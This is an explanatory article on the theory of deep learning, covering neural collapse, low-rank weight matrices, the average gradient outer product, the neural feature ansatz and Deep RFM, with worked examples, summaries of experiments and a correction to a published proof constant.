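# Average gradient outer product explanations of neural collapse and low-rank weights

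## What are neural collapse, low-rank weights and the average gradient outer product?

Neural collapse is a pattern in the internal representations of neural networks that classify inputs, most often images. Late in training, such a network maps all the training examples of a class to nearly the same point, and the points for different classes are equally far apart. Trained networks also tend to have weight matrices of low rank, so each layer responds to only a few of the directions in which its input can vary. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) is a matrix, computed from a predictor and its training data, that shows which directions of change in the input would change the output most. Since 2022, a group of researchers that includes Mikhail Belkin of the University of California San Diego has argued that networks learn by amplifying those directions. In 2024, some of them proposed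 this amplification as a cause of neural collapse.

### Layers, rank and regularization

A layer of a neural network multiplies its input vector h by a table of adjustable numbers, the weight matrix W, and then applies a fixed nonlinear function φ to each entry of the result, so the next layer receives φ(Wh). A common choice of φ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A classifier stacks several such layers and ends with a linear layer that gives each class a score. The vectors that pass between layers are the network's features. Training adjusts the weights by gradient descent, which takes many small steps to lower the loss, a measure of the error on the training examples.

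The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its outputs. If a 512 × 512 weight matrix has rank 10, all its outputs lie in a ten-dimensional space. The singular value decomposition writes the matrix as W = USVᵀ, where the columns of V are perpendicular input directions, S is a diagonal matrix of non-negative singular values, and the columns of U are perpendicular output directions. Multiplying by W measures the input along each direction in V, scales each measurement by its singular value, and rotates the result with U. The rank is the number of singular values above zero, though people also call a matrix "low rank" when a few singular values are large and the rest are negligible. Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Drusvyatskiy (2024), in *Linear Recursive Feature Machines provably recover low-rank matrices*, write that gradient-based training of deep nonlinear networks often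 produces such matrices, and that engineers use this structure to fine-tune language models quickly.

One reason training favours small or simple weights is weight decay, an explicit penalty on the squared size of the weights. With weight decay, training minimizes the loss plus (λ/2)‖θ‖², where θ is all the weights together and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Another reason is implicit regularization, a tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that comes from the optimization procedure and not from any term in the loss.

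Starting gradient descent from zero and adding slight weight decay can lead to almost the same weights. For example, suppose a linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has to fit one training example, the input (3, 1) with target 10. Infinitely many weights fit it, including (0, 10) and (3, 1). Gradient descent from zero ends at (3, 1), because every step on this example is a multiple of (3, 1). This is also the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, so slight weight decay leads to almost the same answer from any starting point. The finished weights can therefore look the same under either cause, a difficulty that recurs in the study of neural collapse and low-rank weights.

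Kernel ridge regression is an older method with no layers. It predicts the value at a new input z as a weighted sum of z's similarities to the training inputs x, which are measured by a kernel function k(x, z). A ridge penalty keeps the predictor from becoming too large. The user chooses the kernel beforehand, so the ordinary version of the method learns no features.

### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) reported and named neural collapse in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They trained 480 image classifiers from three families (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven standard datasets, ranging from the handwritten digits of MNIST to the photographs of ImageNet. They kept training long after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images. During this terminal phase, the loss continued to fall and the features entering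 the last layer settled into a rigid geometry.

To state it, write μ_c for the mean feature vector of class c and μ_G for the mean over all classes. Two covariance matrices describe the scatter:

Σ_W = the average over all training examples of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ, where c is the class of the example

Σ_B = the average over all classes of (μ_c − μ_G)(μ_c − μ_G)ᵀ

Σ_W is the variation within classes and Σ_B the variation between them. Within-class collapse, or NC1, is the condition Σ_W = 0: every training example of a class has the same feature vector. Real networks only approach this, so researchers track a ratio,

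tr(Σ_W) / tr(Σ_B),

where the trace tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix and so gives the total variance. If one class has features at 0.9 and 1.1 on a line and another has them at −0.9 and −1.1, the variance within classes is 0.01, the variance between them is 1, and the ratio is 0.01. Dividing by the between-class variance matters, because a network could otherwise reduce Σ_W merely by shrinking all its features.

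Papyan and colleagues plotted a different quantity, tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C, where C is the number of classes and † marks a pseudo-inverse. It measures the scatter in each direction relative to the separation of the classes in that direction, so its values can't be compared directly with the plain ratio of traces. *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues, 2024), which makes the main argument for linking collapse to the AGOP, uses the plain ratio.

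Class-mean geometry, or NC2, describes where the collapsed points lie. After the global mean is subtracted, the class means have equal lengths, and the cosine of the angle between any two of them is −1/(C − 1), where C is the number of classes. For three classes, the means form an equilateral triangle and are 120 degrees apart as seen from its centre. For ten classes, the cosine is −1/9 and the angle is about 96 degrees. This arrangement is called a simplex equiangular tight frame, and it spreads equally long, equally spaced vectors around a common centre as far apart as possible. Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues also accept class means that are orthogonal (at right angles to one another). Subtracting the average from orthogonal means of equal length gives a simplex frame.

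Papyan and colleagues listed two further properties. The weight vectors of the final classifier line up with the class means (NC3), and the network comes to choose the class with the nearest mean (NC4). They also proved that NC3 and NC4 follow from NC1 and NC2 when the classifier is optimal for its features, which is a good reason to concentrate on the first two.

Neural collapse limits the rank of the features. If all examples of a class share one feature vector, a ten-class dataset has only ten distinct feature vectors, which span at most ten dimensions however wide the layer is. But features can also lie in a ten-dimensional space while varying widely within each class, so explaining low rank is not enough to explain collapse.

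Neural collapse appears regularly, but how much it matters for performance is less clear. Papyan and colleagues credited the terminal phase of training with better test accuracy, with a median gain of about 0.35 percentage points. But accuracy fell in three of their 21 pairings of dataset and architecture, by as much as 2.7 points for DenseNet on ImageNet. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) confirms the collapse on training data but reports that it fails on test data, using a ResNet on CIFAR-10 as an example. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* goes further, concluding that inspection of the feature layers of deep networks does not support the hypothesis. Part of this disagreement is probably about the degree of collapse and whether one looks at training examples or new ones. Exact collapse is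 a limit, and *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) notes that the deepest features usually come closer to it than intermediate ones without reaching it.

The original measurements covered only the last layer. *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (Parker and colleagues, 2023) found some degree of collapse in most intermediate layers, typically more in deeper ones. Collapse in these earlier layers is called deep neural collapse. Almost all the reduction in within-class variance occurred in the shallower layers, while the angles between class means kept widening with depth. Collapse required only the early layers on simple datasets, but the whole network on harder ones. In 2022, Hangfeng He and Weijie Su had measured an exponential improvement from layer to layer, a result that Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues cite. The two findings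 are consistent, because if each layer removes a constant fraction of the remaining within-class variance, the first few layers remove most of it.

The usual theory of neural collapse rests on the unconstrained features model, which treats the features as freely adjustable and ignores the data. A theory of collapse in early and intermediate layers should also explain how the network produces collapsed features from actual images.

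### The average gradient outer product

The gradient ∇f(x) of a predictor f is the vector of its partial derivatives at the input x. Multiplying this column vector by its own transpose gives a square matrix, the outer product, and the AGOP is the average of these matrices over the n training inputs:

AGOP(f) = (1/n) [∇f(x₁)∇f(x₁)ᵀ + … + ∇f(xₙ)∇f(xₙ)ᵀ]

Take the function from the earlier example, f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂. Its gradient is (3, 1) everywhere, so the average changes nothing and the AGOP is the 2 × 2 matrix

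| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 9 | 3 |
| x₂ | 3 | 1 |

The second row is a third of the first, so the matrix has rank one. Its only non-zero eigenvalue is 10, with eigenvector (3, 1). The perpendicular direction (1, −3) has eigenvalue zero, and moving from any x to x + (1, −3) leaves f unchanged.

For any direction z, the number zᵀ AGOP(f) z is the average squared rate at which f changes along z. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) note in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* that the top eigenvector is therefore the unit direction along which small perturbations of the data have the largest average effect on the output.

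The gradient of a nonlinear function differs from point to point, so the average of the gradient outer products can have a higher rank than any single one. For example, f(x) = x₁x₂ has gradient (x₂, x₁). On a dataset of the two inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), one gradient points along each axis, and the AGOP is half the identity matrix, which has rank two, the highest possible for two-dimensional inputs. The AGOP has low rank when the predictor varies along only a few directions of its input space, in which case f(x) = g(Ax) for some matrix A with few rows.

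For a classifier with several outputs, one sums the outer products of each output's gradient. One can also compute a separate AGOP for every layer by taking the gradient with respect to the features entering that layer and treating the rest of the network as the function f. The calculation requires a differentiable predictor and some data, but no knowledge of how the predictor works inside. Statisticians had used closely related matrices for years to find the few relevant directions in high-dimensional regression problems before anyone applied them to neural networks.

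### The weight Gram matrix and the neural feature ansatz

The counterpart on the side of the weights is the weight Gram matrix WᵀW, also called the neural feature matrix. Inserting the singular value decomposition gives

WᵀW = (USVᵀ)ᵀ(USVᵀ) = V S UᵀU S Vᵀ = V S² Vᵀ,

because the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors and UᵀU is therefore the identity. The output rotation U has dropped out. What remains is the set of input directions V and the squared factor by which the layer stretches each of them. Since zᵀWᵀWz equals ‖Wz‖², the weight Gram matrix measures how strongly the layer amplifies a direction, just as the AGOP measures how strongly the output depends on it. WᵀW also has the same rank as W.

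Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed that the two matrices agree in a trained network. In one demonstration, they trained two networks to detect glasses in photographs of faces, one with its first layer frozen and the other with all layers trainable. Both fitted the training data equally well, but the second had a much lower test error. The diagonal of its first layer's weight Gram matrix, which has one entry per pixel, came to show the outline of a pair of glasses.

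Their conjecture is the neural feature ansatz. In its current form it is the statement that, for each layer of a trained network,

WᵀW ∝ (AGOP)^α for some power α > 0,

with the AGOP taken at the input of that layer. The 2022 preprint had plain proportionality, without an exponent. The version in *Science*, whose publication UC San Diego's *How Do Neural Networks Learn?* (2024) announced, led later authors to use α = 1/2. A power leaves the eigenvectors alone and only changes the contrast between eigenvalues, so that with α = 1/2 eigenvalues of 100 and 1 become 10 and 1.

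The square root can be derived in a network of two linear layers, f(x) = W₂W₁x, whose AGOP is W₁ᵀW₂ᵀW₂W₁. If the layers start out balanced, meaning that W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ, gradient descent in infinitely small steps keeps them balanced. The AGOP then equals W₁ᵀW₁W₁ᵀW₁ = (W₁ᵀW₁)², so W₁ᵀW₁ is exactly its square root. With L linear layers, the same argument gives α = 1/L for the first layer, as Tansley and colleagues proved. The exponent in these networks therefore depends on depth and is 1/2 only when there are two layers.

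For ordinary nonlinear networks, the ansatz remains an empirical conjecture. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025) call it "an educated guess" in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, and Tansley and colleagues constructed nonlinear networks that violate it. The 2022 preprint contains proofs only for restricted settings, such as a single training example with the trainable layer starting from zero.

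Measurements nevertheless strongly support the ansatz. Researchers treat each matrix as one long list of numbers and compute the correlation between the lists, where 1 is a perfect match. On 121 classification tasks with tabular data, Radhakrishnan and colleagues found a median correlation above 0.85 in networks with five hidden layers. They initialized the first-layer weights close to zero and subtracted the initial weights from the final ones before computing the Gram matrix, and both steps improve the match. *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) adapts the ansatz to networks that scan an image patch by patch. The correlation exceeded 0.9 in every layer of AlexNet and VGG13 models that others had trained on ImageNet, even though neither step was used. The *Science* version, *Mechanism for feature learning in neural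 networks*, adds evidence from recurrent networks and transformer-based language models. The agreement still varies with initialization, architecture, dataset and training procedure, according to Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) in *Emergence in non-neural models*.

### Recursive feature machines

If the AGOP captures what a network learns, it might be used to learn features without a network. The recursive feature machine (RFM) does this by repeatedly fitting a predictor, usually by kernel regression, with a matrix M that sets how much each input direction counts towards similarity. M starts as the identity. After each fit, RFM computes the predictor's AGOP and replaces M with the AGOP or a power of it. If M is the AGOP of 3x₁ + x₂, for example, the squared distance between two inputs that differ by (d₁, d₂) is (3d₁ + d₂)², so inputs with the same value of 3x₁ + x₂ count as identical.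 RFM doesn't use backpropagation, the layer-by-layer gradient calculation that trains ordinary networks. Deep RFM, the layered version, applies the AGOP and then a random nonlinear map at each layer.

### Cause or by-product?

These ideas suggest an explanation for both neural collapse and low-rank weights. Suppose a layer amplifies the directions that matter for the output and shrinks the rest. It draws examples of one class together if they differ mostly in the directions it shrinks, and its weight matrix has few large singular values if it amplifies only a few directions. Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues call this operation "projection onto the AGOP". The term is imprecise because multiplying by the AGOP or its square root rescales directions and removes only those with eigenvalue zero.

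The second condition does not always hold. Mallinar and colleagues trained networks and recursive feature machines on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. A rank-four solution exists, but both kinds of model learned features that were not low-rank.

The ansatz describes a resemblance between two matrices in a trained network. Because the AGOP is itself a function of that network's weights, a high correlation cannot show which matrix shaped the other, or whether something else shaped both. Weight decay is an obvious candidate for a common cause. Papyan and colleagues used it in all 480 of their runs, and Boix-Adsera and colleagues point out that earlier researchers had already derived both low rank and neural collapse from conditions that must hold wherever training converges. Implicit regularization by gradient descent is another candidate. It is therefore unclear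 whether projection onto the AGOP produces collapse and low rank or whether both follow from something else.

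## How can a gradient outer product collapse classes?

In a trained network, it is hard to tell whether the weights shape the AGOP or the reverse. Deep RFM avoids this problem by fitting a separate predictor at each layer, computing that predictor's AGOP, and multiplying the data by the AGOP's square root. This isolates the effect of the multiplication. Why the multiplication can merge the examples of a class is easiest to see when the predictor is linear.

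### The linear case

Let the columns of a matrix X be the N training inputs, and let the columns of Y be their labels. The labels are one-hot: the column for an example of class c has a 1 in row c and zeros elsewhere. Suppose that a linear predictor f(x) = Bᵀx fits these labels exactly, which means BᵀX = Y. The column b_c of B is the gradient of the score for class c, and it is the same at every input. Adding up the outer products for the C classes gives

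AGOP(f) = b₁b₁ᵀ + … + b_C b_Cᵀ = BBᵀ.

Call this matrix M, and let √M be the matrix with the same eigenvectors and the square roots of the eigenvalues. If we replace every input x by √M x, the inner products between the new vectors are

(√M X)ᵀ(√M X) = XᵀMX = XᵀBBᵀX = (BᵀX)ᵀ(BᵀX) = YᵀY.

The entry of YᵀY for a pair of examples is 1 if they belong to the same class and 0 if they don't, so every new vector has length 1. Two examples of the same class have squared distance 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so they coincide, and examples of different classes are at right angles. A single multiplication therefore produces both within-class collapse (NC1) and orthogonal class means (NC2). Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues treat this as the ideal case for Deep RFM.

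The second property depends on the square root. Multiplying by M instead gives Mx = BBᵀx = By, which is b_c for every example in class c. Each class still collapses to one point, but these points are the columns of B, which need not be orthogonal. For instance, if class A has the single example (1, 0) and class B has the single example (1, 1), the exact linear fit has b_A = (1, −1) and b_B = (0, 1). M then maps the two examples to vectors 135 degrees apart, while √M maps them to vectors 90 degrees apart.

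The square root also matches how a recursive feature machine reweights its inputs. The reweighted squared distance (x − z)ᵀM(x − z) equals ‖√M(x − z)‖², so a kernel with weights M on the original data gives the same values as an ordinary kernel on √M x. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) makes the same observation for kernels based on inner products.

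The features collapse in one step because the predictions have already collapsed. For any linear predictor, whether or not it fits the labels, XᵀBBᵀX is the matrix of inner products between its predictions. After the multiplication, the features are therefore a rotated copy of those predictions and exactly as collapsed. If the input vectors are linearly independent, a linear predictor can fit any labels, including randomly shuffled ones, and the same step will collapse the shuffled classes. So collapse alone is not evidence that a model has found a real pattern in its data.

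### An example with four points

Consider two classes with two examples each, in three dimensions:

| Input x | Class | √M x |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) | A | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 0, −1) | A | (1, 0, 0) |
| (0, 1, 1) | B | (0, 1, 0) |
| (0, 1, −1) | B | (0, 1, 0) |

At the start, each point is closer to a point of the other class (distance √2) than to the other point in its own class (distance 2). The class means are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and every point lies at distance 1 from its class mean, so the variance within classes is 1. Each class mean has squared distance ¼ + ¼ = ½ from the global mean (½, ½, 0), so the variance between classes is ½ and the NC1 ratio is 1/½ = 2.

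Only one linear predictor fits the labels. The two examples of class A differ only in the third coordinate and must get the same scores, so the weight on that coordinate must be zero. The predictor is therefore f(x) = (x₁, x₂), and its two outputs have gradients (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The AGOP is diag(1, 1, 0), which is its own square root. Multiplying by it sets the third coordinate to zero, and the NC1 ratio falls from 2 to 0.

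The same reasoning applies to every exact linear fit. If a linear function has equal values at two points, its slope along the line joining them is zero. M therefore maps the difference between any two points in the same class to zero. A nonlinear function can have equal values at two points and still be steep at both, so the one-step argument fails for nonlinear predictors.

### The Deep RFM algorithm

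Exact linear fits are rarely available for real data. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers and the training set has 50,000 images, far too many for a linear function to fit arbitrary labels. Deep RFM uses a kernel predictor instead, and repeats the operation layer by layer. Given the features X at one layer, it performs five steps:

1. Divide each feature vector by its length.
2. Fit a kernel predictor f(z) = αk(X, z) to the labels, with coefficients α = Y(k(X, X) + γI)⁻¹. Here k(X, X) is the table of similarities between all pairs of training examples, and γ is the ridge penalty.
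3. Compute M, the sum of the outer products of f's gradients over all training examples and classes. The algorithm leaves out the division by N, which would only rescale M.
4. Multiply every feature vector by √M.
5. Apply a random nonlinear map Φ(x) = σ(Wx + b). The entries of W are random numbers that never change, b is an optional random offset, and σ is the ReLU or the cosine function.

The output of step 5 is the input to the next layer. After the last layer, the algorithm normalizes the features once more and fits a final kernel predictor to classify them.

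Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 in a convolutional form. It learned edge detectors similar to those in convolutional networks, and performed considerably better than convolutional kernels that can't adapt to the data. That version used several rounds of fitting and reweighting within each layer, while the version of Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues uses one round per layer.

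Steps 4 and 5 together compute σ(W√M x + b), which is an ordinary layer with weight matrix W√M, so the finished model has the form of a neural network. The layer's weight Gram matrix is √M WᵀW √M. The average of WᵀW over the random draws of W is a multiple of the identity, so the Gram matrix is on average proportional to M. Deep RFM therefore satisfies a version of the neural feature ansatz by construction. This version has exponent α = 1 and uses the AGOP of the layer's own kernel predictor instead of the AGOP of the remaining network.

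The kernel predictor need not be very accurate for this to work. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* considers targets that depend on the input only through a few linear combinations of its coordinates. The first kernel fit captures mainly the low-degree component of such a target, but the AGOP of that fit still identifies all the relevant directions, which the next fit can use.

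### Why the nonlinear map is needed

Some datasets never collapse, no matter how often one repeats steps 1 to 4. Let class A consist of (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and class B of (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The function f(x) = x₁x₂ separates them, with value 1 on A and −1 on B. Its gradient is (x₂, x₁), and the average outer product M over the four points is the identity matrix, so multiplying by √M leaves the data unchanged.

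No other matrix can collapse the two classes to separate points either. To merge the two points of class A, a linear map must send their difference (2, 2) to zero, and to merge the points of class B it must send (2, −2) to zero. These two directions span the plane, so a map that did both would send all four points to the origin. Repeating the multiplication doesn't help because a product of matrices is also a matrix, and normalization changes only lengths.

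If the points now pass through four ReLU units that compute the positive parts of x₁ + x₂, −x₁ − x₂, x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, the outputs are (2, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 2) for class B. Points in the same class are still 2√2 apart. But the four vectors are now linearly independent, so a linear predictor can fit their labels exactly, and its AGOP collapses both classes in one step. The nonlinear map only puts the data in a form in which a linear map can merge the points of each class.

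I chose those four units by hand, and Deep RFM draws its units at random.

With enough random units, some will usually do the same. *The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks* (2021) gives the geometric reason. Suppose that for each point in one class, some unit separates that point from the whole other class. If that unit is oriented correctly, its ReLU output is positive at the point and zero on the other class. The sum of these outputs is positive on the first class and zero on the other, so the layer's outputs are linearly separable.

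*Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes* (Liu and Yang, 2026) proves that two successive random ReLU layers make two classes linearly separable with high probability, even if the classes are unbounded. Each class must be a union of finitely many convex pieces that are a positive distance from the other class's pieces, and the pieces must also satisfy a condition on the directions between them. With everything else fixed, the sufficient number of units grows at most linearly with the intrinsic dimension of the data, but it can grow exponentially with other geometric quantities. Linear separability is weaker than the exact linear fit that one-step collapse requires, so these results explain why a random layer makes the next predictor's task easier, but they don't guarantee that the next AGOP step will complete the collapse.

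Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues explain that, for high-dimensional data, a random nonlinear map acts roughly like a linear map that also adds a constant to each point's inner product with itself. This constant makes the points more independent of one another and so easier to fit with a nearly linear predictor. With a linear map, the constant is zero. Their convergence theorem depends on the constant being large compared with the predictor's nonlinearity.

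### Experiments with Deep RFM

To test the mechanism on images, Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues ran Deep RFM on the first 50,000 examples of each of three ten-class datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. The random maps had either 1,024 ReLU units or 4,096 cosine features. Most runs used the Laplace kernel k(x, z) = exp(−‖x − z‖/L), where L sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, but those with ReLU maps on MNIST used a Gaussian kernel. The ridge penalty was zero, so every predictor fitted its training labels exactly.

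The labels in these runs were +1 for the correct class and −1 for the other nine, rather than 1 and 0. In the linear argument, the entries of YᵀY therefore become 10 for a pair from the same class and 6 for a pair from different classes. Samples from the same class still coincide, but the class means are no longer orthogonal. Subtracting the global mean turns them into a simplex frame, which is the form of NC2 that the experiments measured.

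After 18 layers, the features had almost completely collapsed. Inner products, computed after subtracting the global mean and scaling all vectors to length 1, were close to 1 within each class and close to −1/9 between classes, matching a simplex frame of ten classes. The same pattern appeared on SVHN, where some digits are much more common than others. The collapse measures improved roughly exponentially with depth.

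The researchers also computed the NC1 ratio in every layer for the incoming features, after multiplication by √M, and after the random map. On all three datasets, and with both kinds of random map, the multiplication by √M accounted for all the improvement. The random map made the ratio slightly worse.

This is strong evidence about what causes collapse in Deep RFM. The labels affect the features only through the kernel predictor and its AGOP, since W is random and never changes. The model also uses neither weight decay nor gradient descent on its weights, so a layered model can collapse without either. Some regularization remains, however, because kernel regression with zero ridge penalty still selects the smallest-norm function that fits the labels, and this affects the gradients used to compute the AGOP.

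The linear argument does not describe these runs exactly. Fifty thousand vectors in at most 4,096 dimensions cannot be linearly independent, so a linear predictor generally couldn't fit their labels. One would therefore expect the classes to collapse gradually over many layers, as they did, rather than in a single step. The measurements also cover only training examples, so they don't show how tightly new images would cluster.

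### What random features do to distances

A formula that Youngmin Cho and Lawrence Saul published in 2009 explains why the random ReLU map works against collapse. Take two vectors of length 1 at an angle θ, and pass them through a wide random ReLU layer without offsets, scaled so that it preserves length on average. The angle θ′ between the outputs satisfies

cos θ′ = [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / π.

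The new angle is smaller than the old one unless θ is zero, so the layer brings every pair of points closer together, but it has a much larger effect on distant pairs. Random ReLU features therefore push nearby points apart only relative to distant ones. For two examples of the same class 10 degrees apart, the squared distance falls from 0.0304 to 0.0293, or about 4 per cent. For two examples of different classes 90 degrees apart, it falls from 2 to 1.36, or 32 per cent. The ratio of the within-class distance to the between-class distance, a rough stand-in for NC1, rises by about 40 per cent.

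The cause is how ReLU units switch on and off. Two nearby vectors activate almost the same units, and on those units the layer is linear and preserves their difference. Vectors far apart activate different units. If a unit is on for only one of the vectors, the ReLU removes part of their difference on that unit, and if it is off for both, the ReLU removes all of it.

The random map shrinks distances, least of all between nearby points, but some papers have described this effect backwards. Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights*, stated that random layers shrink distances the most between points separated by small angles, which would have made the random map itself a cause of collapse. Gulcu and Güngör (2019), in *Comments on "Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights"*, traced the claim to an error in the distance formula and showed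 that the opposite holds. Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues quote the correct formula for inner products but say that the map increases distances, especially between nearby points. Their conclusion that the random map should not improve NC1 still holds, because NC1 depends on the ratio.

Cosine features can increase the absolute distance between nearby points. The inner product of two such feature vectors approximates a kernel, which in these experiments was of Laplace type and fell off sharply as soon as two points differed. With a bandwidth of 1, for instance, points at distance 0.1 have a kernel value of exp(−0.1) ≈ 0.905, so their features have squared distance 2 − 2 × 0.905 = 0.19, or a distance of about 0.44.

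Without the AGOP steps, the effect of the ReLU layers would accumulate. Applying the formula 18 times reduces an angle of 90 degrees to about 20 degrees, but an angle of 10 degrees only to about 7.5. The ratio of the squared distance at the smaller angle to that at the larger angle grows from 0.015 to 0.14. *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (Jakub and Nica, 2023) shows that the angle between any two inputs to a random ReLU network tends to zero with depth, and faster in networks of finite width than this formula predicts. Inputs from every class approach a single direction, so the whole dataset collapses, which is different from neural collapse.

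In Deep RFM, each multiplication by √M has to reverse the increase in the ratio caused by the random map before it, and then reduce the ratio further. Examples that already coincide still coincide after the random map, because the layer applies the same map to every example.

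## What has been proved about this collapse?

Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues support their experiments with two theorems. The first describes Deep RFM layer by layer when its kernels are almost linear. The second, which doesn't involve Deep RFM, shows that collapsed features minimize the regularized loss of a kernel predictor when the similarities between data points are optimized along with the predictor.

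### Why a nonlinear kernel can act like a linear one

El Karoui (2010), in *The spectrum of kernel random matrices*, studied kernels of the form f(xᵀz/d), where d is the dimension of the data and the number of points grows in proportion to d. The points are random vectors with mean zero. Two such vectors are nearly at right angles, so xᵀz/d is close to zero, and near zero a straight line approximates f well. The exception is the similarity of a point to itself. If every point has squared length d, then xᵀx/d = 1, and the straight line misses the true value by f(1) − f(0) − f′(0). The table of similarities is therefore close to

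(a constant) + f′(0) XᵀX/d + [f(1) − f(0) − f′(0)] I,

and El Karoui proved that the error of this approximation vanishes as d grows.

Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues drop the constant and rescale, which leaves a linear kernel plus a multiple of the identity. The Gram matrix of the data, A = XᵀX, contains all inner products between training examples. The predictor's kernel matrix becomes A + λ̂I, and the random map turns an incoming Gram matrix G into G + λ_map I. The parameters λ̂ and λ_map measure how far the predictor's kernel and the random map, respectively, are from linear.

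Ordinary choices give values that are not especially small. For f(t) = eᵗ, the formula gives λ̂ = e − 2 ≈ 0.72. For random ReLU features, the Cho–Saul formula has value 1/π and slope 1/2 at a right angle, so λ_map = (1 − 1/π − 1/2)/(1/2) ≈ 0.36.

### One layer as a filter

Deep RFM with no ridge penalty has coefficients Y(A + λ̂I)⁻¹. If only the linear part of the kernel contributes to the gradients, the gradients of the class scores are the columns of X(A + λ̂I)⁻¹Yᵀ, and the AGOP is

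M = X(A + λ̂I)⁻¹YᵀY(A + λ̂I)⁻¹Xᵀ.

After multiplication by √M, the inner products between examples are

XᵀMX = P YᵀY P, where P = A(A + λ̂I)⁻¹.

An eigenvector of A is a pattern of values across the training examples, and its eigenvalue a is large if the data vary strongly in that pattern. P multiplies the pattern by a/(a + λ̂). If λ̂ = 0.2, then 90 per cent of the label signal in a pattern with a = 1.8 reaches the next layer, but only half of the signal in a pattern with a = 0.2 does.

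YP also equals the predictions of linear ridge regression with penalty λ̂ on the training data. The kernel predictor fits the labels perfectly, but the term λ̂I corresponds to narrow spikes at the training points, and the gradient of the linear part leaves out those spikes. The kernel's nonlinearity therefore acts as a ridge penalty, although the algorithm doesn't include one.

This formula implies both low rank and collapse, but under different conditions. YP has one row per class, so P YᵀY P has rank at most C, the number of classes, after a single step and for any λ̂. The same bound holds for M and for the layer's effective weight matrix W√M. Collapse generally also requires P to be close to the identity, so that P YᵀY P is close to YᵀY.

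Take four vectors of length 1, with x₁ and x₂ in class A and x₃ and x₄ in class B. All are at right angles except x₁ and x₃, whose inner product is 0.8. The NC1 ratio starts at 3.3. Up to a rotation, one AGOP step moves the examples of class A to these positions, and those of class B to the mirror images:

| | x₁ | x₂ | NC1 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ̂ = 0.2 | (0.70, 0.20) | (0.83, 0) | 0.065 |
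| λ̂ = 0.002 | (0.994, 0.004) | (0.998, 0) | 0.000016 |

The features have rank two in both cases, but x₁ and x₂ nearly coincide only when λ̂ is small.

A filter of the same form appears in the linear recursive feature machine, which has no random maps. In *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines*, Cheng, Kiani and colleagues (2026) analysed this machine with a ridge penalty λ and data that vary equally in all directions. If the model currently gives a direction weight b, the filter keeps a fraction b²/(b² + λ) of the signal in that direction. With unlimited data, the first update finds exactly the subspace on which the targets depend, and later updates only change the weights of the directions.

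P YᵀY P depends directly on the labels, whereas a fixed kernel does not. Kothapalli and Tirer (2024), in *Can Kernel Methods Explain How the Data Affects Neural Collapse?*, wrote the NC1 ratio as a function of the kernel matrix alone and used it to compare kernels that describe very wide two-layer networks. On Gaussian data, the neural tangent kernel, which describes training in very small steps, gave no more collapse than the kernel of an untrained network. A kernel that adapts to the training data gave more collapse, but it could fail to match real networks on high-dimensional data with classes of unequal size that are not linearly separable. These results fit the idea that collapse requires features that depend on the labels.

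### Convergence over many layers

Let G_l be the Gram matrix after the AGOP step that leads into layer l. The random map adds λ_map I, the next AGOP step applies the filter, and a fixed factor 1/κ restores the scale:

G_{l+1} = P YᵀY P/κ, with A = G_l + λ_map I.

Let n be the number of examples per class. The theorem of Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues states that, for every layer from the second onwards and any ε between 0 and 1,

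‖G_{l+1} − YᵀY‖ ≤ (1 − ε)‖G_l − YᵀY‖ + O(λ̂²/λ_map²),

provided that λ̂ is at most a universal constant times (1 − ε)λ_map/[2(1 + 1/λ_map)n]. The norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The distance to the collapsed Gram matrix YᵀY thus shrinks exponentially with depth until it reaches a small remainder. The theorem assumes that the data have at least as many dimensions as points, that the initial Gram matrix has full rank, and that both kernels have exactly the linear-plus-identity form. The factor 1/κ replaces the algorithm's normalization of each vector to length 1.

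One constant in the proof is wrong, and correcting it improves the result. At collapse, A equals A* = YᵀY + λ_map I. YᵀY has eigenvalue n on the C label patterns and zero elsewhere, so

(A*)⁻¹YᵀY = YᵀY/(n + λ_map).

The paper gives (1 + 1/λ_map)YᵀY instead. With λ_map = 1 and n = 100, the correct factor is 1/101 and the printed one is 2. The error carries over to the paper's scaling constant, κ = 1 − 2λ̂(1 + 1/λ_map). To map YᵀY exactly to itself, the constant should be κ = [(n + λ_map)/(n + λ_map + λ̂)]². With the printed κ, collapsed features stay collapsed but are slightly too long, by more than the stated remainder allows. This doesn't affect NC1, because the ratio does not depend on overall scale.

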